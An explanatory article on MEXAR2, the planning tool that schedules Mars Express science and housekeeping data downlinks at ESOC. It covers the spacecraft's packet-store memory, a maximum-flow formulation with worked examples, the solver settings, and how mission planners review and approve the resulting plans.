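# MEXAR2: planning data downlinks for Mars Express, and why its operators accepted it

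## The data-downlink problem on Mars Express

Mars Express is a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft that has orbited Mars since 25 December 2003. It was ESA's first mission to another planet, launched from Baikonur on a Soyuz-Fregat rocket in June 2003. It carried seven instruments, including a high-resolution stereo camera, a spectrometer for mapping minerals and a radar that probes kilometres below the surface. It also carried a small lander, Beagle-2, which never made contact. ESA planned for one Martian year (687 days) of observations, but Martin, Titov and colleagues (2025) report in *Mars Express* that the orbiter was still working some twenty-one years later. Its controllers work at the European Space Operations Centre (ESOC) in Darmstadt, Germany.

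MEXAR2 is a program that helps the mission planners at ESOC, who prepare and approve the spacecraft's plans, decide when to send the data in each part of its memory to Earth. Researchers at ISTC-CNR, an institute of the Italian National Research Council in Rome, developed it from a prototype they had built before the launch, and the planners have used it since February 2005. Engineers call the transmission of stored data a "dump". MEXAR2 produces a dump plan, which is a timed list of commands that each send data from one section of the memory. The planners can adjust the plan or compare it with alternatives, and they decide what to use. Both ESA and the developers call the program artificial intelligence. It involves no machine learning, and they mean the older branch of the field concerned with planning and scheduling, in which a program searches for a schedule that meets a set of constraints.

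### Why the data have to wait

According to ESA's archive description of the mission, the main antenna and the instruments are both fixed to the body of Mars Express, so the whole spacecraft has to turn to aim either of them. In regular operations it points either at Mars to observe or at Earth to transmit, so it must store all its observations in memory before sending them home.

The orbit adds to the competition. Mars Express circles the planet every six and three-quarter hours on a long ellipse that comes within about 250 km of the surface. The instrument teams have to share the minutes around this lowest point, which *Mars Express science planning and operations and their accuracy* calls "prime time". The source is a set of slides from about 2005 by Pischel, Hoffmann and colleagues, who planned the mission's science and flew the spacecraft. On each orbit, the spacecraft could normally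 turn once towards the ground below and once towards some other fixed direction.

Contact with Earth is also intermittent. A ground station can receive the signal only during a pass, while the spacecraft is above its horizon, and in the mid-2000s Mars Express had about four passes a day. Controllers switched the transmitter off during eclipses and when Mars blocked the view, and kept fixed slots free for maintenance. Science planners also cut into passes when they judged an observation worth more than the transmission time. *Using an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Perform Science Data Downlink Planning*, by Rabenau, Cesta and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of these constraints. Its first author, Erhard Rabenau, was a mission planner at ESOC. According to the paper, a single pass could break up into several downlink windows, intervals in which the spacecraft can transmit to a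 station at a known rate. Some windows lasted less than thirty minutes and others several hours. The planners used every window above a minimum length.

### A memory made of separate compartments

The memory held about 9.4 gigabits (Gbit), or about 1.2 gigabytes. Its designers divided it into packet stores, sections of fixed capacity that were each reserved for one instrument or one kind of data about the spacecraft. The stores could not exchange data, so a full store could not use free space in another.

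Each instrument had one science store, except the camera, which had two. The stores ranged from 300 Mbit to 4 Gbit, and the designers sized them to hold roughly two days of typical output. A science store works as a ring, so once it is full, new data overwrite the oldest. Any data overwritten before transmission are permanently lost.

Housekeeping data, which describe the spacecraft's own condition, go into stores of another kind. They consist of many small items, such as event reports and acknowledgements of commands, and their stores held between 5 and 200 Mbit. Rabenau and colleagues compare such a store to a bucket. When it is full, any new data spill over and are lost. The stores come in pairs. At midnight the spacecraft switches from store A to store B, or back, and the planners then send down the previous day's data as early as they can, ahead of any science, because controllers need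 them to check that the spacecraft is safe. A housekeeping dump also has to run through the entire store, whereas a science dump can stop after any interval and resume later from the same place.

Only one store can transmit at a time. ESA prohibited parallel dumps because they would have put too much load on the memory unit. While the camera's data is being transmitted, all the other stores keep filling.

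Suppose an instrument has a 300-Mbit store that already contains 200 Mbit, and its next observation will add 150 Mbit. Unless the spacecraft first sends at least 50 Mbit from that store, the observation will destroy 50 Mbit of earlier data. Sending 50 Mbit takes eighteen and a half minutes at 45 kbps (kilobits per second), a rate Mars Express often had to use. Free space in other stores would not prevent the loss, nor would a long downlink window that opens an hour after the observation.

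The total of 9.4 Gbit is therefore a poor guide to how safe the data were. In *MEXAR2 Support to Space Mission Planners*, Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, who developed MEXAR2, put average production at around 2–3 Gbit a day, so the memory as a whole could hold nearly four days' worth. But they write that individual stores often came close to their limits, because downlink windows were irregular and had different data rates, and one camera observation could produce a file of nearly 1 Gbit.

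When data went missing, scientists could ask for the observation again, but a repeat could not fully replace the original. According to Pischel and colleagues, no two orbits of the planned mission covered the same point on the surface under the same lighting and from the same distance.

### How long a day's data take to send

Mars Express transmits faster when Mars is closer to Earth and when a larger antenna receives the signal. Rabenau and colleagues give a range of 28 to 182 kbps, and Cesta and colleagues a range of 45 to 182 kbps. The lower limits probably differ because they come from different phases of the mission. ESA's archive lists a minimum rate of 28 kbps from June 2004 until 7 January 2005, and 45 kbps from 8 January until early March. MEXAR2 entered daily use in February, so the lower limit given by its developers, Cesta and colleagues, matches the minimum rate at that time.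 Neither group gives this explanation. The archive also records a top rate of 228 kbps in the last four months of the nominal mission, above the upper limit in both papers.

For a day's production of 2.5 Gbit, the middle of the developers' range, the rates work out as follows.

| Rate (kbps) | When it applied | Time to send 2.5 Gbit | Volume sent in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Minimum, June 2004 to early January 2005 | 24.8 hours | 0.8 Gbit |
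| 45 | Minimum, January to early March 2005 | 15.4 hours | 1.3 Gbit |
| 76 | Minimum, most of March 2005 | 9.1 hours | 2.2 Gbit |
| 91 | Minimum, late March to mid-July 2005 | 7.6 hours | 2.6 Gbit |
| 182 | Upper limit in both papers | 3.8 hours | 5.2 Gbit |
| 228 | Highest rate of the nominal mission | 3.0 hours | 6.6 Gbit |

Pischel and colleagues base their figures on eight hours of transmission a day. For a 35-metre antenna they give 0.8 to 5.2 Gbit a day, which matches rates of 28 to 182 kbps. At 182 kbps, an average day's data can be sent with hours to spare. At 45 kbps, sending the same data takes almost twice the time available, and at 28 kbps it would take more than 24 hours of continuous contact.

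Science planners budgeted downlink time much as they did electrical power and cut observations to fit, so they did not schedule 2.5 Gbit of observations day after day on a 28-kbps link. But they tended to use all the time available. ESA had originally committed to returning 500 Mbit of science data a day, which even the slowest link can carry in five hours. Then it brought in additional ground stations, the possible volume rose to several gigabits a day, and the instrument teams produced data to match. Rabenau and colleagues say that science planning "very often fully utilised" the channel during the nominal mission. That left little or no margin for resending data if a transmission failed.

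The slides by Pischel and colleagues give some outside confirmation that this was a practical difficulty. They cover science planning in general and do not recommend a new dump-planning tool, but they list "on board data overflow during low data rate phases" among the mission's problem areas. They do not give the amount of data lost.

Housekeeping data is sent before any science data. A 200 Mbit store, the largest size, takes about 18 minutes to downlink at 182 kbps and about two hours at 28 kbps. The science stores use the remaining capacity, which in months with low data rates was much less than the length of the windows suggests.

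All these calculations depend on how much data an observation will produce, which planners often knew only roughly. The instruments compress their data before storing them, and repetitive data compress more than varied data, so the stored volume depends on what the instrument observes. For some instruments the volume differed from the prediction by 10% or more, according to Rabenau and colleagues. The camera's output depended on the target, as Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues (2006) explain in *MEXAR2*, a longer paper by the developers. This was troublesome because the camera was one of the heaviest users of memory.

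In the made-up case above, a 10% error turns the expected 150 Mbit into 165 Mbit. A plan that had cleared exactly 50 Mbit would then lose 15 Mbit, even if every command ran correctly. Planners could guard against this by keeping some room free in each store, but doing so took transmission time that another instrument might need. When they learned in time that a store held more than expected, they had to replan quickly, before the commands went up to the spacecraft.

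### From observation request to dump command

Dump planning comes late in a long process that starts with observation requests, which ESA calls Payload Operation Requests. Each request is a scheduled instrument operation with its expected data volume. *User Interaction with an Automated Solver* (Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues, 2004) describes how scientists, mission planners and flight dynamics specialists negotiate over the requests well in advance. They accept or reject each one and give the accepted ones a start time.

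The main product of this bargaining is the medium-term plan, which covers four weeks. Slides by Pischel and colleagues give the schedule for preparing the plan for 14 March to 11 April 2005. Work began on 29 December 2004. By 12 January the science side had fixed a first version of the spacecraft's pointings, and ESOC then spent almost four weeks checking them and turning them into commands. From 18 February the instrument teams prepared their detailed requests, one week of operations at a time. The first of those weeks began on 13 March, sixty days after the first version of the pointings was fixed.

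The last refinement is the short-term plan, which planners made every one or two days and sent to the spacecraft as part of its commands. (The label has moved about. Pischel and colleagues use "short term" for a three-day round before each week of operations, and ESA (2013) uses it for a stage four weeks ahead of execution.)

While the medium-term plan is still open, scientists can move an observation that would overfill a store. A day or two before execution, the planners can do little except choose which store to send data from and for how long, so they may be unable to fix an overflow that nobody noticed earlier.

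A single medium-term plan could contain more than 400 observation requests, and for some instruments each request listed around ten successive data rates, timed from an event in the orbit, usually the moment of closest approach. The plan also had to cover about 112 station passes (four a day for twenty-eight days), many of them in several pieces. Most instruments switched off between observations, with one or two operations per orbit and at most eight a day, but the plasma analyser ASPERA produced data around the clock. The standard request form had room for only one packet store per instrument, so it left out the camera's second store.

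### How planners managed before MEXAR2

During the cruise to Mars and the commissioning of the instruments in orbit, the planners scheduled every dump by hand. They soon gave this up because of the workload and what Rabenau and colleagues call "the unlimited potential for error".

They then turned to a Visual Basic program that ran on an office PC and did part of the work. This earlier dump tool needed two inputs. The first was a file of the available downlink windows, grouped into "dump days" that each began with the first window after midnight. The second was a list of data shares, which gave the volume each instrument would send down on each dump day. These figures presumably came from the data share plan that the science planners had negotiated. The tool quickly generated the dump commands, which someone then had to carry across a firewall into ESOC's planning system.

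The shares were the weak point because they fixed how much of an instrument's data to send on a given day without accounting for when the instrument produced them. Data could therefore be overwritten even when the shares added up perfectly. For example, an instrument's share might be 200 Mbit whether it observed at two in the morning or at ten at night. Data from the earlier observation would be in the store from early morning and might have to be dumped early to make room for the next observation. Data from the later one would not exist until the evening, so a dump at noon could not include them.

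To check whether any store would overflow, planners combined the tool's list of dumps with the expected data volumes in an Excel spreadsheet. If one did, they changed the shares by hand, ran the tool again and rechecked the spreadsheet. Only one store could transmit at a time, so extra minutes for one instrument had to come from idle time or from another instrument, and fixing one overflow could cause another. Rabenau and colleagues say that a workable plan usually took several such rounds. As the instruments produced more data, it became more urgent to send each batch soon after its creation, but planners could not arrange this with daily shares.

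The method also affected which observations scientists could request. For a time, planners worked to the rule that all data should reach Earth within a day of being created. Rabenau and colleagues attribute this mostly to the limits of the processing that produced the dump plan. The spacecraft's memory required only that data leave a store before new data replaced them, and the planners later relaxed the rule to match.

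Accounts of this period differ on how much of the work people did by hand. In their longer 2006 paper, Cesta and colleagues write that a dedicated team produced the downlink commands "mostly manually" during the first six months at Mars, and that the planners were badly overloaded. In the same paper, they call the procedure that MEXAR2 replaced "semi-manual" and say that the old software did little more than check constraints. Rabenau and colleagues describe a tool that generated a complete plan once it had the shares. ESA's *Artificial intelligence boosts science from Mars* (2008) refers to "human-operated scheduling software".

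Much of the disagreement probably arises because the accounts describe different periods. ESA's archive dates the end of the commissioning phase at Mars to 4 June 2004, so the developers' six months fall almost entirely within the period when Rabenau also says planners did everything by hand. The two descriptions of the old software are harder to reconcile. Rabenau's is more specific, naming the inputs and outputs, and he worked on the planning side at ESOC, although two of MEXAR2's developers are among his co-authors. By his account, the procedure MEXAR2 replaced in 2005 was semi-automatic, which is the relevant baseline for the later claim that MEXAR2 halved the planners' work.

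## How MEXAR2 computes a dump plan

The earlier dump tool divided each day's transmission time without accounting for when the instruments produced their data. Rabenau and colleagues describe correcting this fault as the most important change in MEXAR2. MEXAR2 reads the data-rate profile in each observation request and a file of orbit events that fixes the profile's times. It uses them to calculate how much data will enter each packet store, and when.

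The planners supply the rest of the input: the downlink windows with their data rates, a description of the packet stores, and the volume already in each store when the plan begins. If the new plan directly follows the previous one, MEXAR2 carries these volumes over. Planners can also write rules for dumps that the requests do not cover. One kind of rule ties the dumps of one store to the arrival of data in another. Rabenau and colleagues give the example of an auxiliary store that receives an entry each time the camera observes. This is presumably the second camera store, which the standard request form leaves out. Other rules require a dump of a particular store on one day or every day.

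All of this is fixed input to MEXAR2, which computes only how much data to send from each store and when. It cannot move an observation or lengthen a downlink window.

### The model

Cesta and colleagues build the problem from four kinds of object:

- A packet store has a fixed capacity and a priority.
- A downlink window has a data rate, a start time and an end time.
- A store operation puts a given volume of data into one store at a given moment.
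- A dump command sends a given volume from one store to Earth between a start time and an end time.

The stores, windows and store operations describe the situation. A plan is a set of dump commands.

An instrument fills its store gradually, but the model treats all the data from a store operation as arriving the instant the operation ends. This changes little for an instrument that has to point at Mars, since the spacecraft cannot transmit during the observation. Housekeeping data accumulate all day, so the model represents them as a series of small store operations at regular intervals, as Emanuele Tresoldi explains in his 2007 University of Milan thesis, *Optimization Algorithms for Data Transmission Planning and Scheduling Problems*. Tresoldi restated the developers' model and then solved it by a different method. His work is independent of the developers but not of ESA, because his co-supervisor,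 Alessandro Donati, worked at ESOC.

A valid plan has to meet these conditions:

- No store ever holds more than its capacity, so nothing is overwritten.
- Every dump lies within one downlink window, and no two dumps overlap.
- By the end of the planning period all data have reached Earth, except for science data that still fit in their stores.
- Each housekeeping store is empty by the end of each mission day, after a single uninterrupted dump.

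For the science stores, the conditions come down to simple bookkeeping. Following the developers, Tresoldi cuts the planning period at every moment when data enter a store or the data rate changes. Take one of the resulting intervals and a store with capacity *c*. The store holds *y* at the start, the spacecraft sends *x* during the interval, and *d* arrives at the end. The store then holds

*y′ = y − x + d*

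The spacecraft cannot send data it does not have, so *x* must lie between 0 and *y*. To avoid overwriting, *y′* must not exceed *c*. The stores share the channel, so the sum of their values of *x* must not exceed the data rate multiplied by the length of the interval. A science plan is a set of values of *x*, one for each store in each interval, that satisfies these limits.

### An example with two stores

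Suppose store A has a capacity of 100 Mbit and contains 90, while store B has a capacity of 60 Mbit and contains 50. A single window can carry 80 Mbit. After it closes, A receives another 60 Mbit and B another 30.

To avoid any loss, the spacecraft must send at least 50 Mbit from A (90 + 60 − 100) and at least 20 Mbit from B (50 + 30 − 60). These minimums add up to 70 Mbit, which leaves 10 Mbit of the window for either store. If the spacecraft used the whole window for A, the fuller store, B would need to hold 80 Mbit and would lose 20.

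| Sent from A (Mbit) | Sent from B (Mbit) | A after new data | B after new data | Data lost (Mbit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 70% full | Overflows | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 100% full | 100% full | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 90% full | 100% full | 0 |
| 56.25 | 23.75 | 93.75% full | 93.75% full | 0 |

A person can work out a valid plan for two stores and one window on paper. A medium-term plan has many more stores and windows, and each choice changes what data is left to send in later windows.

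### Placing the housekeeping dumps

MEXAR2 works at two levels. At the Data Dump level, where nearly all the difficulty is, it calculates how much data to send from each store in each window. At the Packet level, it turns these volumes into timed commands.

MEXAR2 places the housekeeping dumps first. They are hard to place because each must fit whole into a single window. The program uses a backtracking search, which places them one choice at a time and, when it reaches a dead end, returns to an earlier choice and tries another option. This is a common way to solve a constraint satisfaction problem, in which each unknown has a range of possible values and the solution must satisfy every constraint. If the planners have ranked the housekeeping stores by priority, the search can take the ranking into account.

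The placement of a housekeeping dump affects how much room each window has left for science data. Suppose that in the two-store example a 15-Mbit housekeeping dump could go into the 80-Mbit window or a later one on the same day. In the earlier window, it would leave only 65 Mbit for science, 5 Mbit less than the minimum. MEXAR2 detects the shortfall when it allocates the science data, then searches for another housekeeping arrangement and repeats the science calculation. With the housekeeping dump in the later window, the science data fit. The program alternates between the two steps until it has a complete plan or runs out of housekeeping arrangements.

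Tresoldi's program for the full problem skips the search and puts each housekeeping dump in the first window with enough room, leaving the remaining capacity for science data. This is simpler, and controllers want the housekeeping data early. In the case just described, though, the program would use the earlier window and lose 5 Mbit of science data.

### Allocating science data by maximum flow

A science dump can stop and resume later, so MEXAR2 can divide a store's data among the windows in any proportion. The science calculation depends on this, so Cesta and colleagues do not use that calculation for the housekeeping stores.

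The calculation is a standard one called maximum flow. It finds the most that can be sent through a network of points joined by one-way links, from a starting point called the source to an end point called the sink. The University of Washington course notes *Reductions* compare the links to railway tracks and the points to stations, where goods can pass from one track to another. In a valid flow, according to the NetworkX software tutorial *Dinitz’s Algorithm and Applications*, no link carries more than its capacity, and the amount arriving at every point except the source and the sink equals the amount leaving it.

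To use this method, the developers had to express dump planning as a network, a step that mathematicians call a reduction. The bookkeeping equation suggests how such a network can look, though the developers' version may differ in detail:

- Each store becomes a chain of links that runs through time. A link in the chain carries whatever the store holds from one interval to the next, and its limit is the store's capacity.
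- New data enter the chain from the source, through a link whose limit is the volume that the instrument will produce.
- Wherever a downlink window is open, a side link leads from the chain to that window. The window has one link to the sink, whose limit is the volume the window can carry. The side links from all the stores meet there and compete for it.
- At the end of the planning period, each chain leads into the sink, because data still safely on board are not lost.

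Oddi and Policella state in *Improving Robustness of Spacecraft Downlink Schedules* (2007) that the planning problem has a solution when the maximum flow equals the total amount of data to dump. In the network above, that total includes the data that may stay on board at the end. If all of it can reach the sink, there is a plan in which no store overflows. If the maximum flow is less than the total, some data will be lost however the planners use those windows.

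In the two-store example, the stores hold 140 Mbit at the start and receive 90 more later, for a total of 230. Suppose the calculation starts from the poor plan that sends 80 Mbit from A. The window then carries 80 Mbit to the sink, A's chain delivers the 70 Mbit left in A, and B's chain can deliver only 60 of its 80. The flow is 210 Mbit, 20 less than the total.

The Ford–Fulkerson method, which Tresoldi names as one suitable algorithm, increases a flow by finding a route that can carry more data, which may involve cancelling part of an earlier assignment. In this example, B could send 20 Mbit through the window if A sent 20 Mbit less, and A has room to keep that amount. After the exchange, the window carries 60 Mbit from A and 20 from B, the stores end with 90 and 60 Mbit, and the flow reaches 230. Once no such route remains, the flow is as large as it can be, so the method gives a definite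 answer without trying every combination of dumps.

If the window could carry only 60 Mbit, the calculation would stop at 220 Mbit. The missing 10 Mbit would be the smallest possible loss, however the window was divided.

### Writing the commands

Cesta and colleagues say that once MEXAR2 has set the dump volumes, the step that writes the commands cannot fail. This follows from the way Tresoldi divides time into intervals. No new data arrive during an interval, so the dumps within it fit in any order. MEXAR2 orders them by priority.

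MEXAR2 calculates the length of each dump by dividing its volume by the data rate. At 45 kbps, the window in the example lasts just under thirty minutes. Sending 56.25 Mbit from A takes 20 minutes and 50 seconds, and 23.75 Mbit from B about 8 minutes and 48 seconds. On board, a science dump opens the store for reading and closes it after the set time. MEXAR2 writes the command sequences and their exact times into a template, which ESOC's planning system uses to produce the request for the spacecraft.

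### Leaving room for unexpected data

Any valid plan passes the maximum-flow test, including the example plan that sends 50 Mbit from A and 20 from B and fills both stores. If the instruments produced 10% more data than predicted, A would lose 6 Mbit and B would lose 3.

Oddi and Policella call a plan more robust when its peaks in memory use are lower, because the stores can then absorb more unexpected data. Tresoldi's formula divides the largest volume each store holds during the planning period by that store's capacity. The plan's score is the highest of these fractions, so a lower score is better.

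The best possible score in the example is 93.75%. After the window and the new data, the two stores must together hold at least 150 Mbit of their combined 160 Mbit capacity. They are therefore at least 93.75% full overall, and the fuller store cannot be below that level. Sending 56.25 Mbit from A and 23.75 from B brings both stores to exactly 93.75%. An extra 10% of data from both instruments would now just fit, bringing A to 99.75 Mbit and B to 59.25.

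One way to find such a plan is to rerun the maximum-flow calculation with the stores' capacities set below their real values. With both capacities cut to 95%, the spacecraft has to send 55 Mbit from A and 23 from B, and the window can carry the total of 78. With both cut to 93%, the total rises to 81.2 Mbit and no valid plan remains. MEXAR2 also repeats the maximum-flow calculation to flatten the peaks, using a heuristic that usually improves the plan but doesn't guarantee the best one.

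Tresoldi measured how far the developers' procedure was from optimal. He wrote the bookkeeping equations as a linear program, which standard software can solve to a provable optimum, and tested it on nine cases that the developers had derived from ESA test data. The lowest possible peak averaged 64% of capacity, while the procedure's peak averaged 71%. The procedure reached the optimum in the two easiest cases. In the worst case, its peak was 75%, compared with a possible 59%. These cases used the simplified model, which omits the special rules for housekeeping, so they test the peak-flattening procedure and not MEXAR2 as a whole.

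Even an optimal plan cannot always keep the stores equally full. Suppose that, in the example, A receives only 10 Mbit after the window and B receives 55. To equalize the levels at about 78%, the spacecraft would have to send 58 Mbit from B, which contains only 50. The best plan empties B, which the new data then fill to 92%. Righini and Tresoldi, in *A mathematical programming solution to the Mars Express memory dumping problem*, call a problem "easy" if it can be solved without an optimization algorithm and "difficult" otherwise. In the thesis, easy problems are solved with a formula that equalizes the levels. The formula worked in about 83% of the steps, but none of the nine cases was easy from beginning to end.

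### The four solver settings

Planners can adjust the calculation with four settings. Each improves one aspect of the plan but worsens another, and the developers later measured these trade-offs on mission data.

The input threshold keeps very small dumps out of the plan. Cesta and colleagues say that it and an "output threshold" prevent commands that are too short or send too little data. The input threshold presumably applies to the volume, and the output threshold to the minimum duration described below. If the input threshold were 10 Mbit, a store with 8 Mbit would wait for a later window. The plan would have fewer commands, but the data would reach Earth later and take up space in the meantime.

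Priorities rank the packet stores and can influence where housekeeping dumps go, how science stores share the windows and which dump comes first within a window. Data from a higher-priority store reach Earth sooner, while other stores wait longer and have less free space. In the example, the spacecraft can send at most 60 Mbit from A without losing any of B's data, which leaves A with 10 Mbit free and B with none.

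Robustness cycles control how many times MEXAR2 repeats its attempt to flatten the peaks. Planners can also choose which stores need this protection. Extra cycles take more computing time and may produce more commands, since a plan that keeps every store low tends to take smaller amounts from more of them. Tresoldi found the same trade-off in his own program. In a two-day case, the highest level in any store was about 47% with 21 dumps and 38.5% with 24.

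The minimum dump duration excludes short commands, and its effect depends on the data rate. A five-minute minimum, for instance, corresponds to 13.5 Mbit at 45 kbps and 54.6 Mbit at 182 kbps. At the higher rate, the 80-Mbit window in the example lasts only about seven minutes, so it fits only one five-minute dump. B holds too little data to fill five minutes, so the dump has to come from A, and B loses 20 Mbit. Without the minimum, a plan with no losses exists.

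### Measuring the quality of a plan

The developers compare plans by four measures, including data lost, plan size and robustness. Data lost is the volume of stored data that new data overwrite before the spacecraft can send it. Plan size is the number of dump commands. Fewer commands are better because, as Tresoldi points out, sending each one up to the spacecraft takes up uplink capacity and involves some risk. Robustness concerns the peaks in memory use, as described above.

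The fourth measure, weighted delivery delay, averages what Cortellessa and colleagues call turn-over time, the delay between the end of an observation and the arrival of all its data on Earth, giving some observations more weight than others. If the weight is data volume, a 150 Mbit observation with a delay of two hours and a 50 Mbit observation with a delay of ten hours have a weighted average delay of four hours, compared with a simple average of six.

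The measures can conflict. A plan with few commands may leave stores fuller, and one that sends a favoured instrument's data quickly may delay the other instruments' data. Rabenau and colleagues note that MEXAR2 delivers science data as early as possible, although the mission did not require it. They attribute this to the algorithm sending as much data as it can.

Delivery delay had a larger role in MEXAR, the prototype that the developers delivered in 2002. According to Cortellessa and colleagues, MEXAR's objective was to reduce this delay. It first produced a plan with one of two methods. The greedy solver chose the option that looked best at each step and never reconsidered it, while the random sampler generated plans partly by chance. Tabu search could then improve the plan through small changes, with a ban on recent moves to keep it from returning to plans it had already tried.

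In *Generating High Quality Schedules for a Spacecraft Memory Downlink Problem*, Oddi, Cesta and Cortellessa (2003) tested such methods against a lower bound, a delay that no plan could beat. They classed the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Tresoldi solved the nine benchmark cases optimally in about a hundredth of a second each. The two results are compatible because his basic model does not minimise the delivery delay, and it lets the program divide every dump freely.

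### What "sound and complete" guarantees

The developers describe MEXAR2's algorithm as sound, meaning that every solution it finds meets all the conditions of the model, and complete, meaning that it finds a solution whenever one exists.

The design makes the claim plausible. For any one arrangement of the housekeeping dumps, the maximum flow determines whether the science data will fit, and MEXAR2 fails only when it has no more arrangements to try. This is an advantage over the prototype's greedy solver and tabu search, which can miss a plan without losses even when one exists.

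But the guarantee of soundness applies only to the model, which may not match the spacecraft. A plan that meets every condition in the model can still lose data if a planner enters the wrong starting volume for a store, the camera produces more data than predicted, or a ground station fails during a pass. Robustness gives some protection against such surprises.

The algorithm also cannot enforce a constraint that is missing from the model. When Tresoldi moved from the simplified problem to the real one, he had to add the rule that housekeeping dumps cannot be split, a limit on the number of commands, and the aim of leaving as little data as possible on board at the end. MEXAR2 already handled the housekeeping rule, but its conditions for a valid plan still allow the science stores to be full when the planning period ends, so a valid plan can give the next one a very bad start.

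The solver settings also affect what completeness means. In the example with the five-minute minimum, every permitted plan loses data, but removing the minimum allows a lossless plan. So when a MEXAR2 plan loses data, it may be worth relaxing the settings before concluding that the loss is unavoidable.

Sometimes no settings yield a lossless plan. Cesta and colleagues say that a tool for real operations must always give an answer, so MEXAR2 still produces a plan, and its statistics file lists the volume that will be lost. This volume is not necessarily the smallest possible. In a network like the one described above, the maximum flow minimises the total loss for a single arrangement of the housekeeping dumps, counting every megabit equally whichever instrument produced it. But the algorithm that Cesta and colleagues published replaces each arrangement with the next and has no step that keeps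 the best so far. If one arrangement lost 10 Mbit and the last one tried lost 30, the algorithm as published would return the plan that lost 30.

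## How planners reviewed, changed and approved the plans

When MEXAR2 returns a plan that loses 30 Mbit, the mission planners at ESOC can accept the loss, change the settings and try again, or ask the scientists to move an observation. Both the developers and ESA present leaving these decisions to the planners as deliberate. ESA's web page about the tool, *Advanced Planning for Spacecraft Data Downlink and Telecommands Uplink*, says that the interface works by "keeping the user in the loop". How far this was true depends on what the planners could see and change.

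### Two design requirements

The developers required MEXAR2 to leave ESA's existing data flow unchanged and to take over the repetitive work while leaving the planners in control of the plan. Cesta and colleagues describe both requirements in their longer 2006 paper. In *Continuous Plan Management Support for Space Missions*, Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues explain that they kept the same requirements for RAXEM, a sister tool that schedules the sending of commands to the spacecraft.

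Mars Express was already operating, and other programs at ESOC depended on the files that the earlier dump tool produced. According to Rabenau and colleagues, the team assumed from the outset that MEXAR2 should keep the earlier tool's interfaces, so that planners could switch between the two without disruption. The earlier tool produced requests for ESOC's planning system, a dump plan, and a dump list that planners used in their spreadsheet. MEXAR2 produces its results in the same three forms and adds two new files.

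The developers placed the solver between two conversion modules. One extracted the information the model needed from ESA's files, and the other wrote the results in the formats ESA's staff expected. The developers could therefore change the algorithm without asking ESOC to change the programs around it.

The input no longer included the daily data shares, which planners had adjusted by hand, line by line, because MEXAR2 works out the volumes itself. This was a bigger change than the phrase "existing data flow" suggests. Planners were probably glad to lose this task. The second requirement still preserved their control, but at a higher level than before, since they now set the conditions for the plan and chose between plans while the program filled in the amounts.

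### Setting up a session

A planning session begins with a configuration that specifies the input files for MEXAR2. The file that describes the packet stores also holds their priorities, the robustness settings, and the command sequences that swap the paired housekeeping stores. Planners can create several configurations on screen and select one for each session. For example, they could keep one that ranks the camera's store first and another with no ranking.

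The planner then enters the first and last day of the plan. The developers' illustration of the screen shows a run from 5 to 20 June 2005 (days 156 to 171). A run can also cover a whole medium-term plan, because ESOC's planning system generates the file of downlink windows for that period.

Next, the planner enters how much data is already in memory and which store of each housekeeping pair is in use. When MEXAR2 carries the data volumes over from the previous session, they presumably come from the predictions in that session's plan and so include any errors in them.

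The planner can also set MEXAR2 to include requests from a chosen number of orbits before the plan begins. An instrument may already be producing data when the first day starts, and the program would miss that observation if it used only requests from that day onwards. Rabenau and colleagues describe this setting as a precaution against data loss. It matters most for short plans, where leaving out an observation at the start affects a larger part of the whole.

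Finally, the planner decides whether to apply the priorities, how much robustness to ask for and the minimum length of a dump, then presses the "Compute Dump Plan" button. One area of the screen shows messages while the program works, and another shows the results.

### Dumps that the planners impose

Planners can write rules for particular dumps into event files instead of leaving every dump to the algorithm. Rabenau and colleagues divide the events into absolute events (for one day), periodic events (for every day) and "synchro" events (for whenever data arrive in another store). With a synchro event for the camera's auxiliary store, planners did not have to remember that store after each observation.

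These rules are the most direct control over a plan's contents that the published descriptions mention, but they are fairly coarse. An absolute event specifies a store and a day. The program then finds a time for the dump, and nothing in the description suggests that the planner also sets the starting minute.

A dump imposed by a planner also uses capacity that other stores may need. In the earlier example, the downlink window could carry 80 Mbit and the two stores needed to send at least 70 Mbit between them. If a planner required a 20-Mbit dump from a third store in the same window, only 60 Mbit would remain, and the other two stores would lose 10 Mbit. The planner might accept that loss, but would learn of it only from the results.

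### Reading the results

MEXAR2 writes five files, and the screen adds a summary for each store that the developers call the Data Report.

| Output | Contents | Use in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics file | Downlink capacity, number of dumps per day, and total data generated, sent, left on board and lost | Finding out whether the plan loses data |
| Data Report | Balance of data in and out of each store | Finding the store that loses data |
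| Dump plan | Every dump in time order, with data rate, volume due, volume sent, volume remaining and duration | Checking a single dump |
| Dump list | Data arrivals and dumps in time order | Following how full a store becomes |
| Unused dump windows | Parts of downlink windows that the plan leaves free | Finding time to resend data |
| Operations request template | Command sequences and their exact times | Passing the plan to ESOC's planning system |

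The volume of lost data was the natural thing to check first, since Cesta and colleagues say that the planning team's main concern was to avoid overwriting. The statistics file gives the loss as a single total. If that total is above zero, the Data Report helps locate the loss. For example, if a store can hold 60 Mbit, starts with 50, receives 30 and sends nothing, its balance shows 80 Mbit coming in, 60 left on board and 20 lost.

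A balance for the whole period cannot show when a store was nearly full. A store might finish the fortnight almost empty after spending one night at 99% of its capacity, when a slightly larger observation would have caused data loss. Planners need the dump list to see this, because it shows arriving data alongside the dumps in chronological order. MEXAR2's list already includes the expected volumes, which planners used to merge into a spreadsheet themselves.

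Planners can check the dump plan more closely, because each line contains the figures needed to test it. A dump of 80 Mbit at 91 kbps should last about 14 minutes and 39 seconds, and the volume remaining should equal the volume due minus the volume sent. Planners can do this arithmetic without knowing how maximum flow works.

The operations team can also use the file of unused windows outside the review. If a transmission fails, they can look up where the plan left time free and use that time to recover the data.

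A plan that loses no data is therefore much easier to check than one that loses some. If the predicted volumes are right, a planner can confirm that nothing is lost by adding and subtracting the data for each store and checking that no total exceeds its capacity. When a plan does lose data, the planner can confirm the size of the loss in the same way, but not that the loss was unavoidable. For that, the planner has to rely on the algorithm or look for a better plan by changing the settings. Changing the settings is worth trying because the published algorithm does not always return the smallest loss.

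### A separate tool for drawing the plan

Planners also had a program that displayed the plan graphically, since a store that is about to overflow is slow to spot in columns of numbers. The developers added this separate Java program to MEXAR2 as a plug-in. Rabenau and colleagues attribute the time that planners saved to a comprehensible view of the whole chain of dump activities, which the visualisation software helped to provide.

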